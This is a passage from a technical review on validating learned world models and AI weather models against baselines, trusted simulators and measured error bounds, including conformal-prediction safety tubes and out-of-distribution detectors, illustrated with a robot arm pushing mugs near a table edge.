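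The scoring method can also reverse the ranking. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the lead author of the records study, compared HRES with three AI models that give single forecasts. HRES tended to do best on observed extremes, while the AI models generally did better on scores that also count false alarms. The AI models mostly missed records, and HRES mostly predicted too many. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) statistically adjusted every model's forecasts before scoring them. The AI forecasts then usually contained more information about records than the physics-based ones.

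Newer models still have difficulty with cyclones. Chalumeau and colleagues tested three AI ensembles on 178 storms. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted positions better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score in 2025. But FGN and GenCast tended to underestimate the strongest winds, which the physics ensemble predicted more accurately.

The newer results weaken the general claim that AI weather models fail beyond local records, at least for temperature. They don't contradict the cyclone experiment, because none of the newer studies removed a type of weather from the training data and retrained a model. Predicting a local record also doesn't necessarily test extrapolation. A temperature of 40 °C may break the record in London, but a network trained on the whole world has many examples of it from other places.

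### World models that lose to copying

A prediction score can also be high because little changes between one frame and the next. In *Persistence Floors*, Surazhsky, Elovici and Brafman (2026) report that their navigation world model explained 97.94% of the variance in the next observation's internal representation, while copying the previous representation explained 99.62%. The trained model's squared error was 5.4 times that of copying.

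They call the score from copying the persistence floor, and measure a model's improvement over it as

lift = (score − floor) / (perfect score − floor).

A lift of 1 means the prediction is perfect, 0 means it is as accurate as copying, and a negative value means it is less accurate than copying. For the navigation model, the lift is (0.9794 − 0.9962) / (1 − 0.9962), or about −4.4.

Surazhsky and colleagues then measured the floor for four released world models. Copying explained more than half the variance in 28 of 38 combinations of model, environment and scoring method. All the trained models beat copying on visual predictions, including DINO-WM, the model that Mittal and Gupta calibrated. But in one environment, JEPA-WM explained 95.6% of the variance in a representation of the agent's own position and motion, less than the 97.9% that copying explained. Surazhsky and colleagues could not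 rule out a fault in their test code for that environment.

Using the previous frame as a baseline also changes the interpretation of some published comparisons. The paper that introduced DINO-WM compared it with four other methods on a block-pushing task. By one measure of image similarity, all four methods' predictions of the next frame were worse than an unchanged copy of the previous frame. Information lost in converting their predictions to images may explain part of this. Of 14 recent world-model papers that report prediction quality, 11 gave no simple baseline for comparison.

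The arm's testers could make the same mistake. If ten mugs stand on the table and each push moves only one, a network that predicts no movement is right about the other nine, so its error stays within 2 centimetres for at least 90% of the mugs. Testers should therefore score each push by its largest error on any object, and check how often predicting no movement would also have passed. A high pass rate for that prediction doesn't invalidate the error bound if the test pushes represent the deployment distribution. But it means the test gave the network few chances to get the motion wrong, so the bound may fail quickly if the planner starts making harder pushes.

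### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

Even a large improvement over copying the last value doesn't show that a network has learned the rules behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. On held-out sequences, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in position and easily beat a baseline that repeated the last position.

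Under Newton's laws, the planets' future positions depend on a state made up of their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues used what they call an inductive bias probe to test whether the network generalised according to this state. They created 100 small datasets, each pairing orbits with the values of a simple function of the state, then fine-tuned the network on each dataset and recorded its predictions for other orbits. A network that had learned the state should give similar answers for similar states across these tasks. This network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

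They also fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true state as input.

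In a similar test on the board game Othello, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. The reconstruction was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal next moves as the real board. This suggests that the networks had learned only enough about the board to predict the next move, which was all their original training required.

The probe measures what a network does after further training, so a poor result doesn't show that a frozen component's predictions are wrong anywhere. If the arm's proof needs only the positions of objects, and a test has bounded the errors in those positions, the network doesn't need to represent friction correctly. But builders of world models often train new layers on top of a frozen network, as with Dianjing and V-JEPA 2. If the arm's engineers added a layer to predict whether a glass will tip over, accurate predictions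 of where glasses slide would be weak evidence about tipping, and the new layer would need its own validation test.

### Finding the errors before deployment

The most practical remedy is to test each group of situations separately, which is called stratified testing. Sorting storms by strength was enough to expose the failure of the FourCastNet models trained without strong cyclones, and it required no knowledge of their training data. The arm's testers could similarly sort pushes by object, length, surface and distance from the edge.

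Separate bounds also still hold under some of the changes a planner causes. If the error rate is at most 0.1% in each of four groups, it is at most 0.1% for any mixture of them. The planner can then switch from mostly short pushes to mostly long ones without invalidating the bound, as long as it doesn't pick out the harder pushes within a group. To be 95% confident in all four bounds at once, testers need about 4,400 error-free pushes per group, or 17,500 in total. With 100 groups, the total rises to about 760,000.

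It is hard to collect enough test cases from rare groups. Twenty Category 5 storms were enough to show that a model failed, but a model that succeeded on all 20 could still fail on up to 14% of such storms, at 95% confidence. Testers also have to think of the right groups to test. If the training data are secret, they can't search the data for gaps, so they have to rely on what they know about the objects and the physics.

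Exclusion experiments can show whether a network handles situations missing from its training data, but they require control over those data. Sun and colleagues had to train every version from random weights, because fine-tuning a pretrained model would not have removed what it had already learned. Each version took about a week on four A100 graphics processors, so all 25 took roughly 700 processor-days. Only the developer can do this for a network whose training data are secret. The arm's engineers can leave all glasses out of the robot data for the layers they train, but the frozen network may still have trained on videos of glasses. They could also run the experiment on a smaller open model, though they would have to assume that the frozen network behaves similarly.

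Testing on new objects only partly substitutes for knowing the training data. Testers can print shapes that did not exist when the developer trained the network, so the corpus cannot contain videos of them. But a new shape may slide exactly like a familiar object, such as a mug. The results from single oceans suggest that a network can do fairly well on situations that are new in one respect if it has learned from others that work the same way. Success on printed shapes is therefore weak evidence that the network can predict the motion of objects that move differently, such as a bottle half full of water.

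Comparing the network with baselines takes much less work, and the unknown training data don't affect the baselines. Testers can use copying and a simple friction formula as baselines on the same pushes. Surazhsky and colleagues recommend calculating the copying score at every prediction horizon, since it changes with the time between frames. They also warn that lift can be misleading when a model predicts its own learned representation. Adding something to the representation that changes quickly but is easy to predict, such as a step counter, makes copying look worse without improving the model. Measuring errors in centimetres avoids this problem. A network that beats a baseline on average can still make large errors.

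Testers can also weight errors by their consequences. Suppose that in 1,000 pushes, one network misses one fall, while another misses none but raises 50 false alarms that each stop the arm needlessly. The first network has the lower error rate, at 0.1% against 5%. But if a broken glass costs 100 times as much as a needless stop, the second network's errors are expected to cost half as much.

A score that emphasises extremes may still weight errors wrongly. One score that Biegert and colleagues examined is a squared error restricted to values beyond a threshold. If the threshold is the edge of the table, predicting that a mug will stop 3 centimetres inside the edge when it ends up 3 centimetres beyond it adds 9 to the score. The opposite mistake adds 27, so the score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a missed fall. It has this form so that it doesn't reward forecasters for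 exaggerating extremes. The arm's testers need weights that reflect how serious each kind of mistake is, and should choose them before seeing the results.

As with reweighting for a new planner, weighting can't make up for situations missing from the test, such as pushing a wet glass near the edge. Collecting thousands of these pushes on a real table would be slow and break many glasses.

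## Testing the model against a trusted simulator

A trusted simulator can supply reference outcomes that would be too slow or dangerous to collect on a real table. For example, the simulated arm can push a wet glass off the table thousands of times without breaking a real one.

### What a simulator adds to recorded data

A simulator can save its complete state, so testers can restart from the same moment with a different action. A recording of a robot arm pushing a mug can't show what would have happened if the arm had pushed from the other side, because nobody can put everything back exactly as it was. *Twin Rollouts* (2026) uses simulator restarts to get true outcomes for actions that differ from the ones a video model was given.

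Forks matter because a planner compares several pushes from one starting state. Subramanian (2026, *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*) used them in a simulated world of deformable objects and found that low prediction error does not show that a model distinguishes the consequences of its actions. Disturbing the model's internal state by as much as the action's true effect changed its predictions 190 times as much as changing the action did in one comparison, and 53 times as much in another. The model responded to changes in its internal state but made little use of the action. If most pushes have similar effects, such a model could score well on recorded data and still be useless for choosing between pushes.

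A simulator also gives exact values for hidden quantities, such as an object's mass and friction. Testers can sort the network's errors by these values and check whether the camera images contain enough information to predict the outcome. In Subramanian's test, even full-resolution images combined with the mechanical state contained almost no information about an object's stiffness, so no network could have inferred it from those inputs.

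Simulated trials are also faster. A simulator running 100 pushes per second completes 3 million in just over eight hours, while a real arm would need almost a year. The network may then be the bottleneck. If it needs ten seconds to generate each video, 3 million predictions take almost a year on one machine, though testers can divide them among many machines.

### The two terms of the error

Let r be the place where the mug really comes to rest, s the simulator's answer and g the network's prediction. By the triangle inequality,

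‖g − r‖ ≤ ‖g − s‖ + ‖s − r‖.

The network's error is at most the difference between its predictions and the simulator's, plus the simulator's own error. If the network's predictions are within 0.8 centimetres of the simulator's, and the simulator's are within 1.2 centimetres of reality, then the network's error is at most the 2 centimetres that the arm's planner allows for.

In practice, testers can only show that each distance rarely exceeds its limit. The network's error can exceed 2 centimetres only if at least one distance exceeds its limit, so the rate of such errors is at most the sum of the rates at which the two distances exceed their limits. The bounds in the table apply when no test push exceeded either limit and both tests used pushes from the deployment distribution. Each bound holds with 97.5% confidence, so both hold together with at least 95% confidence.

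| Simulated pushes | Paired real pushes | Network over 0.8 cm from simulator | Simulator over 1.2 cm from reality | Network error over 2 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,700 | 370 | 0.1% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3.7 million | 370 | 0.0001% | 1% | 1.0001% |
| 3,700 | 3,700 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Running a thousand times as many simulations barely changes the total. It reduces only the uncertainty about how often the network is more than 0.8 centimetres from the simulator. The 0.8 centimetres stays the same because it is the actual distance between the two. *SPiDR* (2025), which concerns robots trained in simulation, has a similarly structured bound on the distance between simulated and real dynamics. Two of its terms shrink as the number of samples grows, but a term for the mismatch between model and reality stays the same.

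With the 3,700 real pushes in the last row, testers could have measured the network's error directly and obtained a bound of about 0.1% instead of 0.2%. The simulator is therefore worth using only if they can reuse the measurement of its error. If engineers replace or retrain the network, testers need to repeat only the simulated part. Testers may also assume that the simulator's error bound holds for pushes they never made on the real table, such as those that send a glass over the edge, because the same equations of motion apply. This assumption is easier to defend for a few equations with measured friction than for a network with billions of parameters.

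The inequality also allows for the worst case, in which both errors are in the same direction. Suppose the simulator predicts that a mug will slide 30 centimetres, the network predicts 30.8, and the mug slides 31.2. The network is off by only 0.4 centimetres, but the two terms, 0.8 and 1.2, add up to 2 centimetres. The test therefore can't show that a network is more accurate than the simulator, even when it is.

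### Measuring the simulator against reality

To measure the second term, testers run the same action from the same state in both places. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, sent a robot to a random position, gave it a random command, and compared its state a moment later with a simple mathematical model's prediction. They repeated this many times and used the largest difference as the bound, just as δ is the largest of 3,000 errors.

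For small wheeled robots, 600 pairs gave a bound of 0.198, in a measure that combines position and heading. The bound holds for at least 99.5% of new pairs, with 95% confidence. A larger set of 2,400 observations was consistent with it. For a four-legged robot, 100 pairs gave a bound that holds for at least 97% of new pairs.

Akella and colleagues then added random disturbances up to this size to their model and tried controllers until they found ones that were safe in at least 99% of simulated runs, again with 95% confidence. All 40 runs on the real wheeled robots and all 10 on the real legged robot succeeded. These results are encouraging, but at 95% confidence they rule out only failure rates above about 7% for the wheeled robots and 26% for the legged one.

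The 99% figure also isn't proven to hold for real runs. A simulated run could last 200 steps, and with a 0.5% chance of a larger gap at each step, the union bound adds up to 100% and guarantees nothing. The added disturbances were random at every step, whereas a real robot with a worn wheel may always drift to the same side. The bound on the gap requires independent draws from a fixed distribution of states and commands, so a controller that visits other states can invalidate it, just as a planner can invalidate a held-out test.

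Comparing pairs of simulated and real outcomes is harder when outcomes vary from run to run, because some of the difference is due to chance. *IDEA* (2026) shows that, apart from sampling error, the average distance between pairs can overstate the gap between the simulator and reality but can't understate it. It measures the gap with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over all the ways of matching simulated outcomes with real ones. Pairing outcomes by running the same action in the simulator and in reality is one of those ways, so it can't give a smaller average.

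Some work described as sim-to-real covers only the first term. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, bounded the gap between a simple model of a wheeled robot and a detailed simulator, using 1,000 simulated runs for each sampled state and command. Their bound varies with the state and the command. A controller based on an earlier bound, which ignored the simulator's randomness, collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs, while the new controller had no collisions. But they assume that the simulator is close to reality, and their 95.95% guarantee covers only the average path, so individual runs could hit either wall of a corridor even if the average path goes down the middle.

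### Using simulations without trusting them

Testers can also combine many simulations with a few real trials so that the result stays valid even if the simulator is poor. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimated how well robot policies perform in reality as

estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score),

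where the second average comes from paired trials. It corrects the simulator's bias, but it is uncertain because there are few pairs.

With 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations, the 90% confidence interval for one policy shrank from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method saved roughly 20–25% of the real trials. For a second policy, the interval stopped shrinking within the first 5,000 of 50,000 simulations, at a width set by the differences between paired scores. When real and simulated scores had almost no correlation, simulation did not help.

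Matched pairs are not always possible, as Chen and Weng (2026) point out in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*. Their method uses simulators only to place bets. Before each real trial, an algorithm bets against every candidate value of the true average, using the simulators that have predicted best so far. It rules out a candidate once the bets against it have multiplied the initial stake by 20. Bets against the correct value don't gain money on average, so the chance that they ever reach that threshold is at most 5%. A bad simulator leads to bad bets and a wide interval of remaining candidates, but the 95% guarantee still holds. In their experiments, the intervals were about 52% narrower than those of other methods.

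However, this would not reduce the 3,000 clean pushes that the arm needs, even if the simulator were perfect. The best possible bet against an error rate p multiplies the stake by 1/(1 − p) when a push succeeds. Ruling out p after n successes therefore requires (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which is the same condition as for a test without failures.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, apply the same kind of betting to controllers trained in simulation. They test a new controller on recordings of a safe one already running on the real system, weighting each recorded action by how likely the new controller is to choose it relative to the old one. The simulator's quality affects how much real data the test needs, but not whether the test is valid. They also divide the permitted chance of error among an unlimited series of tests, so the guarantee covers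 every controller ever deployed. The weights must stay below a known limit, which is realistic only if the new controller behaves much like the old one.

### Video models compared with a game engine

In *WMEVAL*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared six interactive world models, which generate video in response to a user's controls, with the game engine Unity. They built nine scenes, including a billiard table, a racing car and a sealed bottle of liquid. They wrote action sequences for each scene, translated them into each model's controls, and ran them in both Unity and the model. Unity provides exact positions and velocities, but they had to use software to estimate these from the generated videos. They gave each model only the tests that its controls allowed.

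Hu and colleagues found three recurring gaps. One was between obeying a command and getting its consequences right. In a rolling-ball scene generated by Google's Project Genie and another model, LingBot-World, movement matched the commanded direction almost exactly, but the motion that followed differed from Unity's by 77% and 49%, respectively. Another gap was between getting single stages right and getting the whole chain of events right. In a scene where a ball should roll into an obstacle, topple it and set off a cascade, an AI judge answered 90% of questions about single stages correctly from Project Genie's videos, against 100% from Unity's. The judge found the whole chain intact in 3 of Project Genie's 15 videos, against 13 of 15 for Unity.

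A second problem was that a model's output could look right without obeying physics. On the billiard table, two models left the ball within a metre of its position in Unity, but their errors in momentum and energy were 27% and 23%. In the bottle scene, HY-WorldPlay's video scored as much more visually similar to Unity's than Project Genie's did, partly because it drew the bottle at about half the right size, so the well-matched background dominated the score.

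The third was that a model consistent in one respect could be inconsistent in another. Waypoint-1.5 produced the steadiest shadows of the six models, but the shadows of different objects implied sun directions that differed by 98° on average, the largest disagreement in the test.

The scores for Unity's own videos indicate how much error the measurements add. The judge rejected two of its 15 chains, and the software measured a 4.9% mechanical error where there should have been none. Some of the remaining differences may be unavoidable, because a model that starts from an image has no way to determine how heavy a ball is. The benchmark also measures only the first term. Unity is a game engine, its liquid is deliberately stylised, and Hu and colleagues did not compare the scenes with real balls or bottles.

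### Consistent predictions about the wrong object

When no simulator is available, a common way to check a world model is to test whether its predictions agree with one another. Mehta and Baviskar (2026), in *IMPLY*, show how this check can fail. In their simulated scene, a puck strikes an object of unknown mass and friction, and the object slides. They ask a model to predict how far it slides at each of five strike speeds, then search for the single object that best explains all five predictions.

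Let f(v, m, μ) be the logarithm of the distance that the simulator gives for speed v, mass m and friction μ, and let dₖ be the distance that the model predicts for speed vₖ. The search minimises

Σₖ (f(vₖ, m, μ) − log dₖ)².

The self-disagreement is the typical size of the remaining differences. It is near zero if a single object can explain every prediction, even if that object is not the one on the table. The anchored version adds two pushes of the actual object, with their observed distances, to the same sum.

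Mehta and Baviskar first tested both scores on artificial models with known faults. One model ignored the object and always predicted the typical slide for each speed. Its predictions were off by a factor of about 1.4, but its self-disagreement was 0.006, close to the 0.005 of a model with the true physics. When the two models were ranked by self-disagreement, the faulty one came out worse in 70% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. With the two observed pushes, the faulty model's score rose to 0.165, and the ranking was correct every time.

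They then adapted V-JEPA 2-AC, the version of V-JEPA 2 that predicts the effects of robot actions, to the scene. When the model was given two pushes of the right object, its average predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true slides across 300 objects. When it was given two pushes of a different object, the correlation was 0.05. Self-disagreement was lower with pushes of the right object for only 52% of objects, close to chance, while the anchored score was lower for 73%. The anchored score also correlated at 0.92 or more with the size of the model's errors.

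The arm could use this method by nudging an unfamiliar mug twice, well away from the edge, before relying on predictions about it. But a good score would not provide the bound that the proof needs. Even with the right evidence, V-JEPA 2-AC's predictions were off by a factor of about 1.4, or about 12 centimetres on a 30-centimetre slide. The simulator also produced the "observed" pushes, the training data and the true answers, so on a real table its errors would affect the score.

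### Replaying imagined runs

When the deployment environment is itself a program, testers can use it as the reference, and the second term disappears. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to imitate text environments, in which an agent types an action and reads a description of the result. Agents carried out whole tasks inside the trained model, and the researchers replayed the same actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate on replay divided by the agents' success rate when they work directly in the real environment. The table gives averages over seven agents for one of the trained models.

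| Environment | Success in the real environment | Success inside the model | Success on replay | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 96% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 91% |
| TextWorld (text games) | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 92% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 67% |

The ratio was typically below 80% in WebShop, mainly because the model could not predict the shop's varied search results. When the runs started from real search results, the ratio for agents using GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

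The ratio is not the share of imagined successes that work in reality, and it can exceed 100%, as it did for GPT-4.1 in SciWorld. For a safety argument, the worrying case is a plan that succeeds in the model but fails on replay. WebShop looks better by that standard than its ratio suggests, because plans succeeded on replay almost as often as inside the model. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini completed every task inside the model but only 69% on replay.

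Weaker agents often had ratios below 70%, which Li and colleagues attribute to actions unlike those in the model's training data. A new planner causes the same shift for the arm.

Li and colleagues also used the model to check irreversible actions. Before buying anything in WebShop, an agent simulated the purchase and went ahead only if the model predicted success. All seven agents did better with this check, but more checking did not always help. GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33% with up to two checks per task, but only to 26% with up to fifty. They think repeated checks change the agent's behaviour and so make the model less accurate. Each extra check also gives a bad purchase another chance to pass by mistake.

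### Why use the network if the simulator is good enough?

If a trusted simulator can run during operation, engineers should probably use it, since the proof then has only one error term. But a simulator needs a complete description of the scene, while a video network needs only the camera image. For their comparison, Badithela and colleagues had to make 3D models of about 120 objects, align the simulated robot and cameras by hand, scan the background and adjust the lighting. A robot arm in someone's kitchen will encounter objects that nobody has modelled and whose mass and friction are unknown.

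The simulator can therefore be trustworthy on a test bench, where testers have measured every object, but unusable in the kitchen. The network can also be more accurate than the simulator, as AI weather models are on many measures, but a test against the simulator could not show this.

*Rollback* (2026) gives another reason: engineers can correct a learned model with data from real actions, which hand-built simulators don't allow. But every correction changes the model, so testers have to repeat the validation.

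### When the network learned from the same simulator

A network trained on a simulator's output can learn the simulator's mistakes. Suppose the simulator ignores the film of water under a wet glass and predicts that the glass will slide 20 centimetres, when it really slides 30. A network trained on that simulator might predict 20.2 centimetres, which is within 2 millimetres of the simulator's prediction but wrong by almost 10 centimetres.

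The inequality still holds, because it doesn't require the two errors to be independent. The first term is 0.2 centimetres and the second is 10. But testers can no longer argue informally that two separate methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. When the training data are secret, they can't rule out that the model was trained on video from their simulator, so they should give agreement between the two no weight as evidence about the second term.

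*Harnessing AI for Inverse Partial Differential Equation Problems*, a 2026 review, notes that numerical simulators generate most benchmarks for learned models of fluids and other physical systems, so a high score may show only agreement with a simulator. In *RealPDEBench* (2026), models trained on real measurements had 9% to 79% lower relative error than models trained on simulated data.

The network can't have memorised newly simulated scenes, but they contain the same faulty physics. A second simulator with different equations can reveal mistakes that only one of the two makes, but it won't reveal the film of water if both leave it out. Engineering standards require evidence that a simulator is credible for its intended use, and for the arm that evidence would have to cover wet glasses. Testers can get it from paired pushes in the middle of the table, where they could see the extra sliding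 without breaking anything.

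## Robot experiments that build measured prediction error into planning

A bound on the network's error makes the arm safe only if the planner leaves room for that error. When the arm takes a new image before every push, the planner can stay 2 centimetres inside the edge of the table. But many robots act several times a second and plan multiple steps ahead, so an error early in a plan affects every later step. A few research groups have built measured errors into this kind of planning. Their work shows that a measured bound can support a guarantee for a robot's whole planned motion, but only under assumptions that the experiments don't fully meet.

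### From one-step errors to a safe plan

The basic method has four steps:

1. Run the world model on validation data and record the error of each one-step prediction.
2. Use conformal prediction to draw an error set around each new prediction, so that the set contains the true next state at a chosen rate.
3. Carry the sets forward through the plan. The state after one step could be anywhere in its error set, so the next set must include everything reachable from there, plus a new prediction error. Engineers call the resulting sequence of sets a tube.
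4. Accept the plan only if the whole tube stays clear of danger.

Suppose the arm slides a mug in three short moves without measuring its position in between. If each prediction can be off by half a centimetre and the errors add up, the tube of possible positions around the predicted path grows in radius from 0.5 to 1 to 1.5 centimetres. The planner must reject a plan that ends 1.2 centimetres from the table's edge, even though the predicted path stays on the table.

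A robot that checks its position after each move can correct part of the error, which keeps the tube narrower. These planners therefore choose both a path and a rule for correcting deviations from it, and calculate the tube assuming the robot follows that rule.

### Calibrated ellipsoids

Nath and colleagues apply this method to planning from camera images. An encoder compresses each image into 5 to 12 numbers. These numbers and their change since the previous image form the latent state that the planner uses. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Nath and colleagues trained both networks from scratch on their own recordings, so the experiments don't test a component with unknown training data.

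The error e of a prediction is the difference between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the image that actually follows. Its score is

r = eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e,

where the matrix Σ describes how large errors typically are in each direction. Let δ now stand for the allowed probability of failure over a plan of T steps. Each step gets an equal share, δ/T, and conformal prediction picks the score q that a new error exceeds with at most that probability. In a task with a 10% allowance, ten steps and 49,400 calibration scores, q is the 48,907th smallest score. The error set contains every e with a score of at most q, which makes it an ellipsoid. If errors along the direction of motion are usually four times as large as sideways errors, the ellipsoid is long and thin, so it wastes less space than a sphere.

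The planner must also keep the tube inside an in-domain region, a larger ellipsoid that contains about 90% of the calibration states. This region is defined by the researchers' own data, so the constraint would also work when the model's training data are unknown. But it restricts only states, so the planner could still choose an unusual action in a familiar state.

Finally, the planner needs a way to identify dangerous latent states. Nath and colleagues trained a classifier on simulated images labelled safe or unsafe. They then used separate unsafe images to set a stricter threshold, so that the probability that the classifier labels a new unsafe image from the same source as safe is at most a chosen value.

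### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the latent state and the controls stay inside their tubes for all T steps. It has three assumptions:

- The error score at each step of the executed plan is exchangeable with the calibration scores.
- The error set at the state the robot actually reaches fits inside the one calculated for the planned state.
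- The correction rule keeps the robot in the tube for every error in the set, when the learned dynamics are replaced by a linear approximation around the plan.

In the proof, each error falls outside its set with probability at most δ/T, so the chance that any of the T errors does is at most δ. If every error stays inside its set, the correction rule keeps the robot in the tube.

Exchangeability is the hardest assumption to defend. The calibration data come from expert controllers, but the safe planner chooses its own actions, which can change the errors. For example, in one task the robot must carry a cube without raising its gripper above 9 centimetres, but a model trained on the recordings tends to raise the gripper higher. The paper's main text calls the calibration data held-out, but its appendix describes them as part of the same expert recordings used to train the models. If the training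 and calibration transitions overlap, the measured errors are probably too small. The effect may be slight for a small network trained on more than 11,000 episodes, but the guarantee would no longer follow.

The second assumption holds automatically in two of the three tasks, where Σ is the same everywhere. The linear approximation is a more serious gap, because the learned network is nonlinear and the theorem does not account for the approximation error. A complete proof would have to bound that error and widen the tube accordingly.

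The theorem also covers only the tube, and the robot is safe only if the classifier is right about every state in it. Calibration limits the classifier's mistakes on randomly chosen unsafe images, but a planner searching for a short route may favour the unsafe states that the classifier wrongly accepts.

### Measured safety and success

Nath and colleagues tested the planner in simulation, with 35 random starts and goals for each task. The table compares it with a version that keeps the safety classifier and the in-domain region but leaves no margin for prediction error.

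| Task | Safe runs, with error sets | Safe runs, without | Safe and reached the goal, with error sets | Safe and reached the goal, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm avoiding a range of angles | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Carrying a cube with the gripper below 9 cm | 94% | 31% | 94% | 28% |
| Moving a rope over a bump | 100% | 69% | 89% | 61% |

The error sets made a large difference in the cube and rope tasks. Adding the in-domain region to the planner without error sets had no consistent effect. It raised the share of safe runs from 25% to 31% with the cube but lowered it from 78% to 69% with the rope. Nath and colleagues did not test the full method without the region.

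There were too few runs to establish a low failure rate. At 95% confidence, 35 safe runs out of 35 rule out only failure rates above about 8%, and the two failures with the cube are compatible with a rate of up to 17%. The researchers set the allowance to 10% for the two-joint arm and the cube, and to 40% for the rope. If these allowances apply to a whole plan, as in the theorem, the theorem guarantees only a 60% chance that the rope stays in its tube. All 35 rope runs were still safe, probably because leaving the tube causes a collision only if the rope is already close to the bump.

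Nath and colleagues also moved a real rope with two Kuka arms, but they used a planner without error sets or safety constraints. The safe planner would have been slow for a moving robot, although a simulation can wait for it to finish. The planner took 0.36 to 0.65 seconds to plan each step, while a step in the recordings lasted 0.02 to 0.05 seconds.

### Planning against the worst plausible outcome

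A world model can also predict a probability distribution over next states. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) use such a model to make a robot plan for unfavorable outcomes. In one example, a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The egg may slide or flip depending on how oily the spatula is, which the camera can't show.

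The LUCID method builds a set around each predicted distribution, containing all distributions that differ from the prediction by less than a calibrated amount and rarely produce states unlike the training data. One network searches this set for the outcome most likely to end in failure, while another learns actions that avoid failure even in that case. The resulting safety filter lets the robot's usual controller act until failure becomes possible in the worst case, then takes over.

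Seo and Bajcsy calibrate the set using the largest prediction error from each whole run, whereas Nath and colleagues treat every transition as a separate calibration point.

The filter's accuracy depends heavily on the size of the set. In a simulated car whose position was randomly disturbed, the filter with the calibrated radius missed 6.6% of the unsafe states and wrongly rejected 2.3% of the safe ones. Halving the radius raised the share of unsafe states missed to 27%, and doubling it raised the share of safe states rejected to 73%.

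In a harder simulation, a robot had to tilt one block so that another slid off it onto a third. The mass and friction of the sliding block varied from run to run. A learned controller failed in 54% of runs, and a filter that considered only average outcomes didn't help. LUCID reduced failures to 19%. When Seo and Bajcsy removed the requirement that outcomes resemble the training data, the filter predicted impossible accidents everywhere and the robot never completed the task.

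Seo and Bajcsy then tested the egg task on a real Franka arm, varying the friction by putting different tapes on the spatula. The filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. In another test, with 20 trials per method, the robot used the worst-case predictions to choose among eight candidate motions, and its success rate rose from 35% to 70%.

The set for the egg task was calibrated on 50 runs. Even if the threshold had been the largest of the 50 scores, up to 5.8% of future runs could exceed it, at 95% confidence.

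Seo and Bajcsy also prove that the filter never overestimates safety if the set contains the true dynamics for every state and action. Calibration can't establish that condition, because it covers only a share of runs like those in the calibration data. They acknowledge that this coverage may weaken as the search for bad outcomes moves away from those data. The search may also miss the worst outcome, and it penalises leaving the set rather than forbidding it.

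### Calibrating a detector with only familiar examples

Both methods need a way to recognise unfamiliar states, and calibration gives a weaker guarantee for this than for the safety classifier. Nath and colleagues calibrated their classifier on unsafe images, which limits how often danger goes unnoticed. A detector of unfamiliar states should ideally be calibrated on unfamiliar states, but researchers can't collect a representative sample of situations they haven't thought of. They have to use familiar ones, and these limit only the false alarms:

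P(alarm | familiar) ≤ α, while P(no alarm | unfamiliar) can be anything from 0 to 1.

A detector that ignores the camera and draws a random number would satisfy this guarantee. With an α of 5%, it would raise an alarm in about 5% of familiar situations but miss about 95% of unfamiliar ones. Seo and Bajcsy state in their appendix that rejecting unfamiliar states depends on the learned score and that calibration alone does not guarantee it.

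*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, a 2025 conference paper by Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, presents UNISafe, a safety filter built around such a detector. UNISafe trains several networks to predict the next latent state and treats strong disagreement between them as a sign of an unfamiliar situation. It steers the robot away from both these situations and known dangers. The researchers trained the world model on their own recordings.

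They set the threshold using held-out familiar runs, and write that transitions above it can be "reliably classified as OOD" (out of distribution). A low false-alarm rate doesn't justify that claim. If one transition in 100 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches all of those but also flags 5% of the familiar ones, only about one alarm in six is correct.

One of their experiments shows how much the missed detections can vary. They trained a world model on 1,000 runs of a simulated car that never entered a dangerous zone, then built safety filters with five different detectors. They calibrated every threshold on the same familiar data, but the filters recognised between 56% and 97% of the unsafe states. The filter based on disagreement recognised 95%, but only 43% when they raised its threshold by 0.3.

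The worst detector checked only whether the predicted state looked familiar. When given an unfamiliar input, world models often predict a familiar-looking state, such as the car reappearing in a safe place. Including the action raised the figure from 56% to 87%. Nath and colleagues' in-domain region may have the same weakness, since it also checks only states.

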